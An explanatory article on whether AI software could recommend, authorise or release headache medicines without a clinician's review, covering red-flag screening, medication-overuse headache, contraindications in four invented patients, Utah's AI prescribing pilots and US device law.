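# When could an AI system choose a medicine without a clinician's check? The case of a request for headache medicine

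## What is being decided when someone asks for a headache medicine?

Headache medicines range from paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States), which supermarkets sell from open shelves, to migraine drugs that many countries supply only on prescription. People choose among them alone or with help from doctors, nurses and pharmacists. They can now also ask software for something for a headache, answer a few questions and get the name of a product. In 2026 the US state of Utah began pilot programmes in which software authorises some prescription medicines itself. The dispute is about the *clinician's check*, a licensed professional's review of one patient's recommendation before that patient gets the medicine.

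Headache is a good test case because it is common, its usual remedies are cheap, and a few of its causes can kill. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimated in *Migraine and other headache disorders* (2025) that 3.1 billion people, about 40% of the world's population, had a headache disorder in 2021. HealthDay (2025) reported a later study's estimate of 2.9 billion for 2023. *The global prevalence of headache disorders of public-health importance* (2025) cites recent estimates that tension-type headache, a pressure or tightness like a band around the head, affects around 26% of people, and that migraine, which causes recurring and often one-sided, pulsating attacks, affects 14 to 15%. Only a minority of people with these disorders get an appropriate diagnosis and treatment from a health care provider, and WHO estimates that half treat themselves, so many people who ask an AI system for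 a headache medicine would otherwise choose one themselves by reading the packet.

### The steps inside the request

Medical schools teach prescribing as a sequence. The standard version comes from *Guide to Good Prescribing* (de Vries, Henning and colleagues, 1994), a WHO manual for students: define the patient's problem, specify what the treatment should achieve, choose a treatment and verify that it suits this patient, start it, give instructions, and monitor the result. For a headache request, it helps to divide the sequence slightly differently, at the points where responsibility can pass from one person to another.

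Someone must first judge the cause of the headache, because a request for a tablet does not establish it. In a teaching summary of the WHO steps, the University of Calgary warns that a patient's request, complaint or question may relate to quite different problems. At this step the clinician looks for a *red flag*, a symptom or fact suggesting a dangerous cause that needs urgent examination.

The next step is to decide whether any medicine is right. De Vries and colleagues list four possible answers to a complaint, alone or in combination: information or advice, treatment without drugs, a drug, and referral to someone else. All four can apply to a headache. Regular sleep, less alcohol and a diary of triggers are often sufficient, according to WHO, and the most common headache with an underlying cause is medication-overuse headache, which comes from taking too many headache medicines. For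 a person who has it, another painkiller is the wrong answer, whichever one is chosen. Software that can only return the name of a product cannot give advice, suggest treatment without drugs, or refer the person to someone else.

The next decision is which medicine to give and at what dose, and it has two parts. De Vries, Richir and Tichelaar (2012) trace this division to a 1984 observational study, in which researchers in Groningen recorded over 500 consultations by 25 general practitioners and 25 specialists and questioned the doctors about their reasoning. The doctors generally started from a standard treatment, taken from a guideline or a *formulary* (the list of medicines that a service may supply), and only then checked whether it suited the patient. This check covers *contraindications* (facts about the patient that make the medicine unsafe for them), interactions with other medicines,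 allergies and pregnancy. Choosing the standard treatment is close to a lookup, which software has done for decades. Checking that it suits the patient depends on facts that software can get only from a record or from the patient.

*Prescribing*, a separate act, means authorising a named medicine and dose for a named person. US state and federal laws limit it to licensed medical professionals, as the news agency AP explained in July 2026. *Dispensing* means preparing the medicine and handing it over, with the legal duties this involves. A pharmacist normally does this, which gives them a chance to check the prescriber's choice. The last step is follow-up, which means finding out whether the treatment worked and continuing, adjusting or stopping it.

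### What nobody checks at the shelf

A person who buys paracetamol in a supermarket goes through the same steps, but almost all of them fall to the buyer.

| Step | Prescription medicine | Paracetamol from a shop shelf |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge the cause | Prescriber | Buyer |
| Decide whether any medicine is right | Prescriber, with the patient | Buyer |
| Choose medicine and dose | Prescriber; the pharmacist looks again | Buyer, from the packet |
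| Authorise | Prescriber | Nobody for this buyer; the regulator has cleared the product for general sale |
| Dispense | Pharmacist | Nobody; the shop limits the number of packs |
| Follow up | Prescriber, if the patient comes back | Buyer, with printed advice to seek help if the pain goes on |

Paracetamol sold this way is a *non-prescription medicine*, one that a shop or pharmacy may sell without a prescriber's authorisation. Britain allows some non-prescription medicines, called *pharmacy medicines*, to be sold only under a pharmacist's supervision. Staff may ask the buyer questions and suggest seeing a doctor instead, according to *Medicines*, published by the MHRA, the country's medicines regulator. For the small packs on the open shelf, the controls limit quantity. The MHRA's *Best practice guidance on the sale of medicines for pain relief*, from 2012, gives a maximum of 16 tablets a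 pack in ordinary shops, recommends no more than two packs per sale, and notes that selling over 100 tablets of paracetamol or aspirin at once is illegal. These limits are meant to reduce overdoses and don't help a buyer who has picked the wrong medicine.

Regulators accept this because they have examined the product beforehand. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) says in *What criteria must drugs meet to be sold over the counter?* that consumers can use such medicines appropriately for conditions they diagnose themselves, that safe use requires no health practitioner, and that the potential for misuse is low. If there is doubt, the manufacturer may have to run a study in which volunteers read the label and say whether the drug is right for them. FDA's *Self-Selection Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2013) offers several ways of scoring the answers. The choice matters because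 a high overall score can hide failures in a small group at risk. In an invented example, 1,000 people take part and 50 of them should not use the drug. If 940 of the other 950 answer correctly and 20 of the 50 correctly decline, then 96% of all participants chose correctly, but only 40% of the people the drug could hurt did. The same problem will come up with software. The FDA guidance adds that a person who chooses correctly may still use the drug incorrectly.

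People who choose a headache medicine without help set a fairly low standard for software to beat. They need to identify the active substances in what they take, recognise interactions and know when to stop treating themselves, according to *Self-Medication Safety Behaviours and Recognition of Pharmacological Risks* (Dho-Nagy, Bán and Brassai, 2026). Identifying the substances can be hard because cough, cold and flu remedies can contain the same painkillers under another name, as *OTC analgesics and drug interactions* points out. In a Polish survey, *Study of Behaviors Related to Over-the-Counter Medications*, 25% of respondents knew that anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen can cause stomach ulcers, and 12.9% knew that they can harm the kidneys. Surveys elsewhere have found much better awareness, in one case 86% for risks to the stomach and gut, so the Polish figures do not describe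 buyers in general.

### Four patients

The difficulty of a headache request depends on who is asking, and four invented patients will serve as examples from here on.

Ana is 29. She has a mild headache of a kind she has had many times before, and no other illness. She could buy paracetamol in a shop without speaking to anyone.

Ben is 66 and asks for ibuprofen. He takes apixaban, an anticoagulant that makes his blood clot less readily, and his record contains the entry "aspirin allergy: wheeze". Both facts affect whether ibuprofen is suitable for him, since it belongs to the same broad family of painkillers as aspirin. His headache may be as ordinary as Ana's, and he could buy the medicine from the same shelf as she does, but the difficulty is verifying that it suits him.

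Carla is 41 and has been diagnosed with migraine. She takes propranolol, a heart and blood-pressure drug that doctors also use to prevent migraine, and she wants more rizatriptan, which treats an attack once it has begun. She is asking for a *renewal*, a further supply, at the same dose, of a medicine that a clinician has already prescribed. A *first prescription* authorises a medicine that the patient has not been prescribed before. Somebody has already judged the cause of Carla's headaches and chosen the drug, so the remaining questions are whether that choice was sound and whether anything has changed since. Propranolol affects the dose of rizatriptan she can safely take.

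Dev is 52 and has a sudden headache, the worst of his life. That is a red flag, and he needs urgent examination before anyone discusses painkillers with him. Software that recommended the ideal painkiller for his age and weight would have failed him by missing the need for that examination.

### Kinds of software, and what people let it do

A *knowledge system* here means any software that takes facts about a person and returns a recommendation. These systems come in three broad kinds.

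One kind works by written rules. Experts state in advance, for example, that if a patient takes an anticoagulant and asks for an anti-inflammatory painkiller, the software must refuse, warn, or ask a further question. Anyone can inspect such a rule and rerun it. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026) describes a version for mental-health chatbots in which every safety decision follows from a named rule and sixteen facts, so a critic can trace a disagreement to one fact or one rule. The paper does not claim that the decisions are clinically well validated, because clinicians have not yet labeled the facts that the software extracts from the conversation. If the software fails to record that Ben wheezed, even a perfect rule about wheezing will not protect him.

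Another kind is a *language model*, an AI system that is trained on text and answers in ordinary language, such as those behind chatbots. It can respond to a patient who writes "my head is splitting and I'm on something for my heart", even though nobody wrote a rule for those words, and it can reply with a question about which heart medicine the patient takes. The drawback is that nobody can determine in advance what it will answer.

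The remaining kind combines the two by having a language model draft a recommendation that must pass fixed rules before it reaches the patient. *MDIA* (2026) describes a chain of language models for clinical questions in which the drug in each draft must be compared with the patient's details, using a short table of dangerous pairs. One entry covers anti-inflammatory painkillers in people with bleeding in the gut. None covers those painkillers with an anticoagulant or an aspirin allergy, so in Ben's case only the language model could catch the problem.

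General safety filters for language models are no substitute, because they assess only the text. *MedGuardBench* (2026) points out that such *guardrails* give the same input the same verdict regardless of whom it affects. A sentence recommending ibuprofen would therefore pass for Ben just as it does for Ana. The paper argues for checks that depend on the patient's profile.

A system that handles a request for headache medicine could be given any of four levels of power. It may *inform*, by explaining what ibuprofen is. It may *recommend* a medicine for this person. It may *authorise* the supply, which for a prescription medicine means prescribing. Or it may *release* the medicine, so that a locker opens or a parcel leaves the warehouse without a human deciding that it should. How a system works does not settle how much power it should have, since a simple rule-based program could be allowed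 to release medicine while a very capable language model is only allowed to inform. Researchers in other areas use similar scales. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* starts with passive tools, followed by software that assists perception and then software that gives advice a clinician must approve.

The big step is from recommending a medicine to authorising it. *Receptiveness of physicians towards artificial intelligence-driven drug prescription* separates software that acts with no physician's input from software that fills in a prescription for a physician to accept, modify or veto. Many designers keep the veto. *Development of a hybrid artificial intelligence framework for pharmacotherapy optimization*, for example, keeps its system advisory and leaves responsibility with the clinician. Utah lets software prescribe without that veto, at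 first only for renewals. In October 2026 it added first prescriptions for acne creams, as HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes. In both cases the prescription goes to a pharmacy, so the software authorises the medicine but does not release it.

Two safeguards soften the jump. A *hard stop* blocks an order outright, whereas a user can dismiss a warning. *Escalation* hands the case from the software to a human clinician. In *The Clinician's Veto*, LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) call for escalation whenever the software's confidence is low, and they want that confidence *calibrated*, so that it matches how often the software is right. They concede that such a system looks more like closely supervised decision support than an autonomous prescriber, which is what they intend.

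### What the check costs, and what it prevents

The case for keeping the check is that a patient's health or circumstances can change and software may miss it. Alan Smith, a family physician who heads Utah's medical licensing board, told AP that when he sees patients after six months, he often finds that their history or situation has changed, and that an earlier prescription does not make a medicine appropriate now. Zavaleta-Monestel, Castro-Gamboa and Mora-Jiménez (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Prescribe Alone*, would let software help monitor and communicate with patients, but want a pharmacist involved when somebody starts a treatment or changes a dose. When LaRocco and colleagues surveyed 136 US prescribers, 5% or less supported letting AI write new prescriptions without a clinician's sign-off, even for low-risk drugs. Support rose to 23.5% for refills of low-risk drugs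 in patients without complex conditions.

Those prescribers know the work but also have a stake in it. Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that promotes laws to license AI medical services, told AP that the resistance comes mainly from economic fears. That may be part of it, but fear of losing income doesn't obviously explain why clinicians would be more relaxed about low-risk refills than high-risk ones.

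One argument for dropping the clinician's check is its cost. FDA's *Nonprescription Drug Product With an Additional Condition for Nonprescription Use* (2024) estimates that consumers would save $33.62 per purchase in time, travel and fees if they could buy certain prescription drugs without seeing a prescriber, with a range from $0 to $67.23. If a check cost $33.62 and caught one serious error in every 10,000 requests, each error caught would cost about $336,000. If it caught one in every 100, each would cost about $3,400, and hardly anyone would give up the check. The check can also cause harm that these figures omit, because some people who face a wait or a fee go without treatment, and their pain isn't recorded as a medication error.

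A clinician's check does not eliminate errors either. De Vries and colleagues cite a study in which medical graduates chose an inappropriate or doubtful drug in about half of cases. The study is over thirty years old and concerned beginners, so it is weak evidence about experienced doctors today. Still, the fair comparison is between software alone and software checked by a busy, fallible reviewer.

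How worthwhile the check is depends on the patient. For Ana it prevents very little harm and is as much of a burden as it is for anyone, while for Dev a missed warning sign could be fatal. To drop the check only for people like Ana, the software would have to tell them apart from people like Dev before any clinician had looked at either, even though both begin by asking for something for a headache.

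## What must be known before a headache medicine can be named?

To tell Ana from Dev before any clinician has seen them, software needs certain facts in a certain order, and it has to stop as soon as one of them calls for something other than a tablet. Cut down to headache, the prescribing steps that medical students learn become five instructions:

1. Look for red flags. If there is one, name no medicine and send the person to a clinician or to emergency care.
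2. Identify the type of headache. If it fits no familiar type, escalate.
3. Count the days each month on which the person already takes something for headaches. If there are too many, advise cutting down.
4. Cross out every medicine with a contraindication in this person.
5. Choose from what is left, with "no medicine" among the choices, and adjust the dose to the person's other drugs.

A programmer could write this basic program in an afternoon, but getting answers to its questions is harder. Each answer can be yes, no or unknown, and a program that treats unknown as no will approve a medicine for the people it has the least information about.

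### Red flags

Doctors call a headache *secondary* when something else, such as an infection, a bleed or a drug, is causing it. SNNOOP10 is a list of 15 warning signs for secondary headache. Medical Algorithms' *SNNOOP10 flags for secondary headaches* pairs the signs with the causes they suggest. For example, sudden onset suggests bleeding around the brain, and older age suggests a tumour or giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can cause blindness. The right-hand column below shows where software could get each fact.

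| Red flag | Where the fact can come from |
| --- | --- |
| Fever or other signs of general illness | Patient, with a thermometer |
| History of cancer | Record or patient |
| Neurological deficit, including reduced consciousness | Examination; the patient may notice weakness or slurred speech |
| Sudden or abrupt onset | Patient |
| Onset at an older age | Record for the age, patient for the onset |
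| New headache, or a change in the usual pattern | Patient |
| Pain that depends on posture | Patient |
| Pain brought on by sneezing, coughing or exercise | Patient |
| Papilloedema (swelling where the optic nerve enters the eye) | Examination |
| Steadily worsening or untypical headache | Patient, over time |
| Pregnancy or the weeks after birth | Patient; record if it is up to date |
| Painful eye with signs such as watering or a drooping lid | Patient and examination |
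| Onset after an injury | Patient |
| Immune disorder such as HIV | Record or patient |
| Painkiller overuse, or a new drug when the headache began | Record for prescriptions, patient for everything else |

Most of these facts have to come from the patient, because medical records are a poor substitute. In *Headache Characteristics in the Neurological Emergency Department*, a retrospective study, only 42% of patients had a detailed description of their headache in the notes. Staff had probably asked whether the pain was a *thunderclap*, meaning that it peaked at once, but they had not systematically recorded the answer. Where the answer is missing, software reading the notes cannot tell whether the patient said yes or no.

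Some facts require an in-person examination. The neurological examination in Practical Neurology's *Diagnosing Secondary Headaches* covers the pupils, the back of the eye, strength, sensation, reflexes, coordination and gait. Software could ask a patient to smile at a camera or walk across the room, but it can't test a reflex through a chat window. Even a normal examination doesn't rule out a serious cause. *What Proportion of Emergency Department Headache Patients With Normal Neurology* (Kelly, Chu and colleagues, 2025) used data from HEAD, a multinational study of emergency patients with headache. Of 3,951 patients with a normal neurological assessment and no known brain condition, 191 (4.8%) had a serious cause.

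*Sensitivity* is the share of people with a serious cause whom the red flags identify, and *specificity* is the share of people without one whom they do not flag. *Emergency MRI in acute dizziness and headache*, a review of emergency scanning, calls both unclear for headache red flags, especially specificity, because few researchers have followed patients forward from their first visit. The best available estimates come from the HEAD data, in which ten of the SNNOOP10 flags together had a sensitivity of 96.5% and a specificity of only 5.1%.

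In a hypothetical group of 1,000 emergency patients, 60 of whom have a serious cause, the flags would at those rates pick out 58 of the 60 and 892 of the other 940. Software that sent everyone with a flag to a clinician would remove the check for only 50 people, 2 of whom would be seriously ill. People who ask an app for a tablet are presumably healthier than people in an emergency department, so more of them should have no flags, and removing the check for those people should be safer. How many more is unknown until someone measures it in that population.

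So a designer who wants the software to be of any use has to decide which flags count for how much. Guidelines give limited help here. *Orchestrator multi-agent clinical decision support system for secondary headache diagnosis* describes a manual review of ten North American guidelines, which yielded 141 distinct features linked to secondary headache. Only seven turned up consistently:

- signs of inflamed arteries at the temple
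- signs of irritation of the membranes around the brain, such as a stiff neck
- general illness
- papilloedema
- thunderclap onset
- a neurological deficit confined to one function or part of the body
- a headache described as the worst of the patient's life, in someone aged 40 or over.

One reasonable design would send people with any of these seven flags to urgent care and people with only the other flags to an ordinary appointment. The thresholds would still be a matter of judgment. Some versions of the list start "older age" at 50 and others at 65. A new headache is a flag at any age, but a 58-year-old's age adds a second flag only in the versions that start at 50.

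There is some evidence that patients can answer red-flag questions without a doctor in the room. *Verification of a clinical decision support system for the diagnosis of headache* tested software that put these questions directly to 653 patients. Specialists judged that 122 of them needed screening for a secondary cause, and the software had warned all 122. That is encouraging, but comparing the warnings with specialists' opinions about who needed screening is a weaker test than comparing them with who actually had a secondary cause.

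### A rule for the worst case

The Ottawa rule is a more exact tool for the danger Dev faces, a *subarachnoid haemorrhage*. This is a bleed into the space around the brain, often from a burst artery, and it typically causes a sudden, extreme headache. Canadian emergency researchers built the rule to decide who can safely go without tests for it. In *Clinical decision rules to rule out subarachnoid hemorrhage for acute headache*, 132 of 2,131 patients had such a bleed. A rule with four features (age 40 or over, neck pain or stiffness, witnessed loss of consciousness, and onset during exertion) caught 130 of them (98.5%). Adding thunderclap onset and limited bending of the neck caught the other two but lowered specificity from 27.5% to 15.3%.

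*Validation of the Ottawa Subarachnoid Hemorrhage Rule in patients with acute headache* reports that the finished rule again caught every bleed in a new group of patients, with a specificity of 13.6%. Given the margin of error, the true sensitivity could be as low as 94.6%, which would mean missing about one bleed in 19. MDCalc, a reference service for medical calculators, mentions a study in a Chinese population that found a sensitivity of 94%.

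The Ottawa rule is for alert patients with a new, severe headache that peaks within an hour, and a clinician has to test the neck. Software can send Dev to hospital if he reports one of the rule's features, but it can't declare him safe if he reports none, because nobody has tried to bend his neck. Someone living alone may also have no witness to a blackout.

### What kind of headache is it?

If there are no red flags, the next step is to identify the type of headache, which can mostly be done through conversation. *A rational approach to migraine diagnosis and management in primary care* treats the patient's account as the most important diagnostic tool and reserves brain scans for people whose history or examination suggests a secondary cause. The useful questions are how long attacks last, what they feel like and how often they come. For patients who have more than one type of headache,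 the paper recommends taking a separate history for each, starting with the most severe.

*New ACP guideline recommends combination therapy for acute episodic migraines in outpatient* (American College of Physicians, 2025) describes migraine attacks as lasting 4 to 72 hours and usually being moderate to severe. Nausea, vomiting or a dislike of light or sound often comes with the pain. Tension-type headache is generally duller and less disabling. Doctors call it infrequent if it comes less than once a month, chronic at 15 or more headaches a month, and frequent in between.

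Getting the headache type wrong matters most for *triptans*, a family of migraine drugs that includes Carla's rizatriptan. They act on serotonin receptors and can narrow blood vessels, including those of the heart. Organon's *MAXALT (rizatriptan benzoate) tablets, for oral use* (2026), the US label for a brand of rizatriptan, restricts the drug to people with a clear diagnosis of migraine. Under the label, if the drug does nothing for the first attack, the prescriber should reconsider the diagnosis before the patient takes it again. The label also describes strokes and brain bleeds, some of them fatal, in people who had taken triptans. In a number of these cases, the stroke or bleed appears to have come first and been mistaken for a migraine.

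An interview can miss information that matters for a diagnosis. In the 653-patient study, the headache software labelled 116 patients as having migraine without aura, the form that comes without warning symptoms such as flashing lights. Specialists who read only the software's summaries counted 129 such patients, and 146 when they also read the medical records. Totals like these can hide disagreements that cancel out, but the increase suggests that the records contained relevant information that patients had not given in the interview.

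### How many days a month?

A person with none of the more alarming red flags may still have *medication-overuse headache*, for which another painkiller is the wrong treatment. The third edition of the International Classification of Headache Disorders (ICHD-3) requires three things for the diagnosis: headache on 15 or more days a month in someone who already had a headache disorder, regular overuse of short-term headache remedies for more than three months, and no other diagnosis that better explains the headache.

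The threshold for overuse depends on the drug. Physiotutors' *Medication Overuse Headache* lists it as 15 days a month for paracetamol and for anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen, and 10 days for triptans. For people who mix several kinds without overusing any one of them, ICHD-3 sets the limit at 10 days in total. Someone who takes rizatriptan on four days a month and ibuprofen on six other days is under both individual limits but reaches the combined limit.

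ICHD-3 says these numbers rest on expert opinion, not formal evidence. They don't show that nine days of triptans are harmless and ten are not. A program needs a cut-off, but it should also warn people just below it.

Overuse is measured in days of use, but a pharmacy's records show tablets. Eighteen rizatriptan tablets could cover six days at three a day or eighteen days at one a day, and the second pattern is well over the limit. Painkillers bought at a supermarket usually don't appear in medical records, so the patient is the only source of that information, and patients lose track. ICHD-3 has a separate diagnosis for people who are clearly overusing several drugs but can't say which or how much. Almost all of them need to keep a diary before anyone can be more precise.

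Software that handles headache requests will often encounter medication-overuse headache. According to ICHD-3, more than half of people with headache on 15 or more days a month have it, and most improve once they stop overusing the medicine. Simple advice or a brochure is often enough to get them to stop. Giving that advice is probably the most useful thing unsupervised software could do for a headache, and it involves no medicine. However, the headaches often get worse for a while during withdrawal, and someone who has been taking opioids or barbiturates heavily should not stop abruptly without medical help.

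### What is on the shelf, and how well does it work?

The table below lists the options for a typical adult, with the usual doses and daily limits from labels and packets. These are lower for some people. The last column gives only the main reasons to avoid each medicine.

| Medicine | Usual single dose | Usual daily maximum | Main reasons not to use it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paracetamol | 500 to 1,000 mg | 4,000 mg; 3,000 mg on some US packs | Severe liver disease; another product that contains it |
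| Ibuprofen | 200 to 400 mg | 1,200 mg without a prescription | Stomach ulcer or bleeding; anticoagulants; a past reaction to aspirin or similar drugs; kidney disease; heart failure; later pregnancy |
| Aspirin | 300 to 650 mg | 4,000 mg | As for ibuprofen; also childhood |
| Naproxen | 220 mg (as naproxen sodium) | 660 mg without a prescription in the US | As for ibuprofen |
| Rizatriptan | 5 or 10 mg | 30 mg | Heart disease; past stroke; uncontrolled high blood pressure; another triptan within 24 hours; certain antidepressants |
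| Butalbital with paracetamol and caffeine | One or two tablets | Six tablets | Past dependence on sedatives; alcohol or other sedatives; porphyria, a rare metabolic disorder |

Ibuprofen, aspirin and naproxen are all *non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* (NSAIDs), so one contraindication tends to rule out all three. Butalbital is a barbiturate, a type of sedative that can cause dependence, and headache specialists generally advise against it as a first choice. The combination also contains 325 mg of paracetamol per tablet. Six tablets supply 1,950 mg, and a person who then took the daily limit of 4,000 mg from a separate packet would exceed that limit by almost 50%.

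Cochrane, an organisation that pools clinical trials, has reviewed the shop-shelf painkillers in people with frequent tension-type headache. Its reviewers express the benefit as a *number needed to treat*, or NNT: how many people must take the drug for one of them to get a result that they would not have got from a dummy tablet. The formula is

NNT = 1 ÷ (share who improve on the drug − share who improve on placebo).

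*Oral paracetamol for treatment of acute episodic tension-type headache in adults* (Stephens, Derry and Moore, 2016) reports that 24 in 100 people were free of pain two hours after taking 1,000 mg of paracetamol, compared with 19 in 100 after placebo. The number needed to treat (NNT), calculated from the unrounded figures, was 22. *Ibuprofen for acute treatment of episodic tension-type headache in adults* (2015) reports an NNT of 14 for ibuprofen 400 mg.

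The data don't show whether ibuprofen or paracetamol works better. The plausible range for ibuprofen, 8.4 to 47, contains the whole range for paracetamol, 15 to 40, and Stephens and colleagues found no difference in the limited evidence that compared the two directly. *Aspirin for acute treatment of episodic tension-type headache in adults* (Derry, Wiffen and Moore, 2017) found that people who took 500 to 1,000 mg of aspirin were more satisfied and needed less additional medication than those on placebo, but it describes the evidence as very limited.

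Freedom from pain is a strict measure of success. If mild pain also counts, the NNT for paracetamol falls to 10, because 59 in 100 people reached that point on the drug and 49 on placebo. By either measure, most of the people who felt better after a tablet would have felt better without one. The trials enrolled people with moderate or severe pain who get these headaches often, so they provide even less evidence about someone like Ana, who has an occasional mild one.

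Because the candidates help so few people and differ so little in benefit, it matters much more that software avoids a harmful medicine than that it picks the most effective one. The trials found no serious side effects with paracetamol or ibuprofen, and no more side effects than with placebo, but they mostly tested a drug over a few hours. Such a trial would not detect a stomach bleed in a 66-year-old on an anticoagulant.

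For migraine, paracetamol 1,000 mg is still only weakly effective, with an NNT of 12 for freedom from pain at two hours. HealthDay's *ACP Issues Clinical Guideline for Pharmacologic Treatment of Acute Episodic Migraine* (2025) reported that the American College of Physicians recommends adding a triptan to an NSAID or to paracetamol for moderate to severe attacks. Software that follows this advice must check each patient for contraindications to both drugs.

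### Running the four patients through

The procedure ends at the first instruction for Dev. He is over 40 and has a sudden headache that is the worst of his life. He therefore meets two of the seven red flags on which guidelines agree, and his age alone meets at least one of the Ottawa criteria. The program should recommend no medicine and tell him to call an ambulance. It should not suggest a painkiller in the meantime, because aspirin and ibuprofen both interfere with clotting, and any tablet gives him a reason to lie down and wait for it to work. It also should not ask how many days a month he takes paracetamol, because it already has enough information to decide and each further question delays the call.

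Ana passes the screening if she reports that her headache is of a familiar kind, that she has no fever or recent injury, and that she takes painkillers on a couple of days a month. Her age makes pregnancy worth asking about, because it is a red flag and would count against ibuprofen later on. Her record may not show an early pregnancy, and she may not know about it herself. If pregnancy is not a concern, paracetamol, ibuprofen and waiting for the headache to pass are all acceptable. The software should also ask whether she has taken a cold remedy today, because it may already contain paracetamol or ibuprofen.

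The fourth instruction is the decisive one in Ben's case, and ibuprofen fails it for two independent reasons. First, he takes the anticoagulant apixaban. Ibuprofen makes platelets, the cell fragments that plug a damaged vessel, less sticky, and it can also erode the stomach lining, so taking it with apixaban makes a bleed more likely and harder to stop. Second, he has reacted to aspirin. Aspirin and ibuprofen block the same enzymes, and in some people this narrows the airways, whichever drug they took. A person who wheezed after aspirin may therefore wheeze after ibuprofen, which Ben's allergy record does not list.

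Either the wheeze or the apixaban is enough to rule out ibuprofen for Ben, so he should still avoid it if a specialist established that the wheeze had been a coincidence, or if his doctor stopped the apixaban. Aspirin and naproxen are ruled out for the same reasons, and without a diagnosis of migraine he has no use for a triptan. That leaves paracetamol. A minority of people who react to aspirin also react to high doses of paracetamol, so the software should ask whether he has taken paracetamol before without trouble.

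All of this assumes that Ben has had this kind of headache before. If it is new, that is a red flag, his age is another under either age limit, and he should see a clinician before he takes anything. If it began after a bump on the head, he needs urgent examination, because an anticoagulant can turn a minor injury into a bleed inside the skull. Ben asked for ibuprofen by name, and a program that checked it against his drug list without first asking about the headache would find a real problem but could miss the more dangerous one.

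Propranolol complicates Carla's case, which otherwise looks like the simplest to automate because she already has a diagnosis and a prescription. The drug raises the level of rizatriptan in the blood. Under Organon's label, adults who take both should use only the 5 mg dose of rizatriptan, at most three times in 24 hours. That total of 15 mg is half the ordinary daily limit. If her prescription is for 10 mg tablets, renewing it at the same dose would repeat an existing mistake. Organon no longer sells its own brand in the 5 mg strength, although other versions exist, so the software can't correct the dose by reordering the brand in a lower strength.

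She also needs to update her answers to earlier questions. According to the label, the safety of treating an average of more than four headaches in 30 days has not been established, and taking a triptan on ten days a month is the threshold for overuse. Uncontrolled high blood pressure rules the drug out, so she needs a recent reading from a clinic or a home monitor. If this week's headache feels different from her usual migraine, her diagnosis doesn't cover it, and she goes back to the first instruction.

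The software also has to find out why Carla takes propranolol before it can decide whether a 5 mg dose of rizatriptan is safe, and her list of medicines may not say. Propranolol prevents migraine, but it also treats angina, the chest pain that comes from narrowed arteries in the heart. If Carla takes it for migraine, the software should limit her to 5 mg of rizatriptan at a time, but if she takes it for angina, rizatriptan is contraindicated at any dose.

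## Where does advice end and prescribing or dispensing begin?

Even if the software has worked through all of this correctly, what it may lawfully do with its answer depends on how strong a statement it makes, who receives the statement and which medicine it concerns. The table lists four sentences of increasing strength and the US law that starts to apply at each.

| Sentence | What the software is doing | US law that comes in here |
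| --- | --- | --- |
| "Paracetamol helps many headaches" | Informing | Little beyond the ordinary law against deceiving consumers |
| "Take 1 g now" | Recommending a treatment to one person | State law on practising medicine; federal law on medical devices |
| "Your rizatriptan is approved" | Authorising a prescription medicine | The federal rule that a prescription must come from a licensed practitioner; state law on who may prescribe |
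| "Your parcel is on its way" | Releasing the medicine | State pharmacy law; the federal prescription rule again, because it penalises dispensing without a valid prescription |

The medicine matters as much as the wording. If the parcel contains paracetamol, very little of the law in the last two rows applies, and an online shop can post it without a pharmacist.

### General information

Software that explains what paracetamol does is much like an encyclopedia, which anyone can publish without a medical licence. It also doesn't become a medical device just because it is about medicine. The federal definition depends on the maker's intent and covers products meant to diagnose, treat or prevent disease.

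Language models make this line hard to maintain. An encyclopedia can't respond to "I'm 66 and I take apixaban, so how much?", but a chatbot will usually try, and within two messages it has moved from informing to recommending. If its maker sells it as a general assistant and tells users not to rely on it for medical advice, a regulator who wants to treat it as a medical device has to argue about what the maker intended. A company that advertises a headache assistant can't claim that it didn't intend a medical use.

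### A recommendation to one person

"Take 1 g now" is treatment advice for a particular person. State definitions of practising medicine vary, but they usually include diagnosing and treating people. Friends and shop assistants give this sort of advice without licensing boards taking action, but a company that gives it to thousands of strangers for money is a more likely target. The first legal concern in *The Chatbot Will See You Now* (Zinsmaster, 2026), a lawyer's account of the Utah renewals programme, is that the software makes clinical judgments and prescribes, both of which state law reserves for licensed professionals. If making a clinical judgment is enough to break that law, a company could do so without its software prescribing anything.

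Under federal device law, a great deal depends on who reads the recommendation. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took some decision-support software out of the definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

1. It does not process medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests and sensors.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, records and guidelines.
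3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional.
4. It lets that professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

The guidance counts pharmacists and nurses, but not patients, as professionals. It treats software that gives recommendations to patients or their carers as a device.

A program could tell a pharmacist that ibuprofen is a bad choice for Ben because he takes apixaban. FDA lists interaction and allergy warnings among its examples of support for a professional, so the program is not a device if it meets the other conditions. The same program is a device if it shows that advice to Ben.

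The fourth condition suggests why. The exemption assumes a reader who can examine the reasoning and disagree with it. A pharmacist knows why anticoagulants and ibuprofen shouldn't be combined, and can notice that the apixaban entry is two years old. Ben can correct the facts about himself, but he probably can't tell whether the rule is sound.

Still, a rule based on who reads the advice is a poor match for risk. An app that tells Ana to take a tablet she could buy in a supermarket counts as a medical device, while software that suggests a prescription drug to a doctor may not.

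FDA's recent changes have widened that gap. The agency revised its guidance on January 6, 2026, and issued the current version on January 29. Critics had complained that the previous version, from 2022, imposed conditions with arguably no basis in the statute, according to the law firm Covington's summary, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

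The important change for prescribing concerns software that names a single option. FDA still holds that a specific treatment instruction fails the third condition, but it now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other criteria. One example is software that recommends a specific antibiotic for a professional to consider, based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. The guidance is not binding, so FDA could resume enforcement. The leniency also covers only software that addresses professionals.

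Under the guidance, software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth condition, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review its reasoning. A program that warned an emergency nurse about Dev would therefore be a device, even though a professional would read the warning. Software that examined a phone video of a patient's face for drooping would fail the first condition, because FDA counts ordinary images as medical images once software analyses them for a medical purpose.

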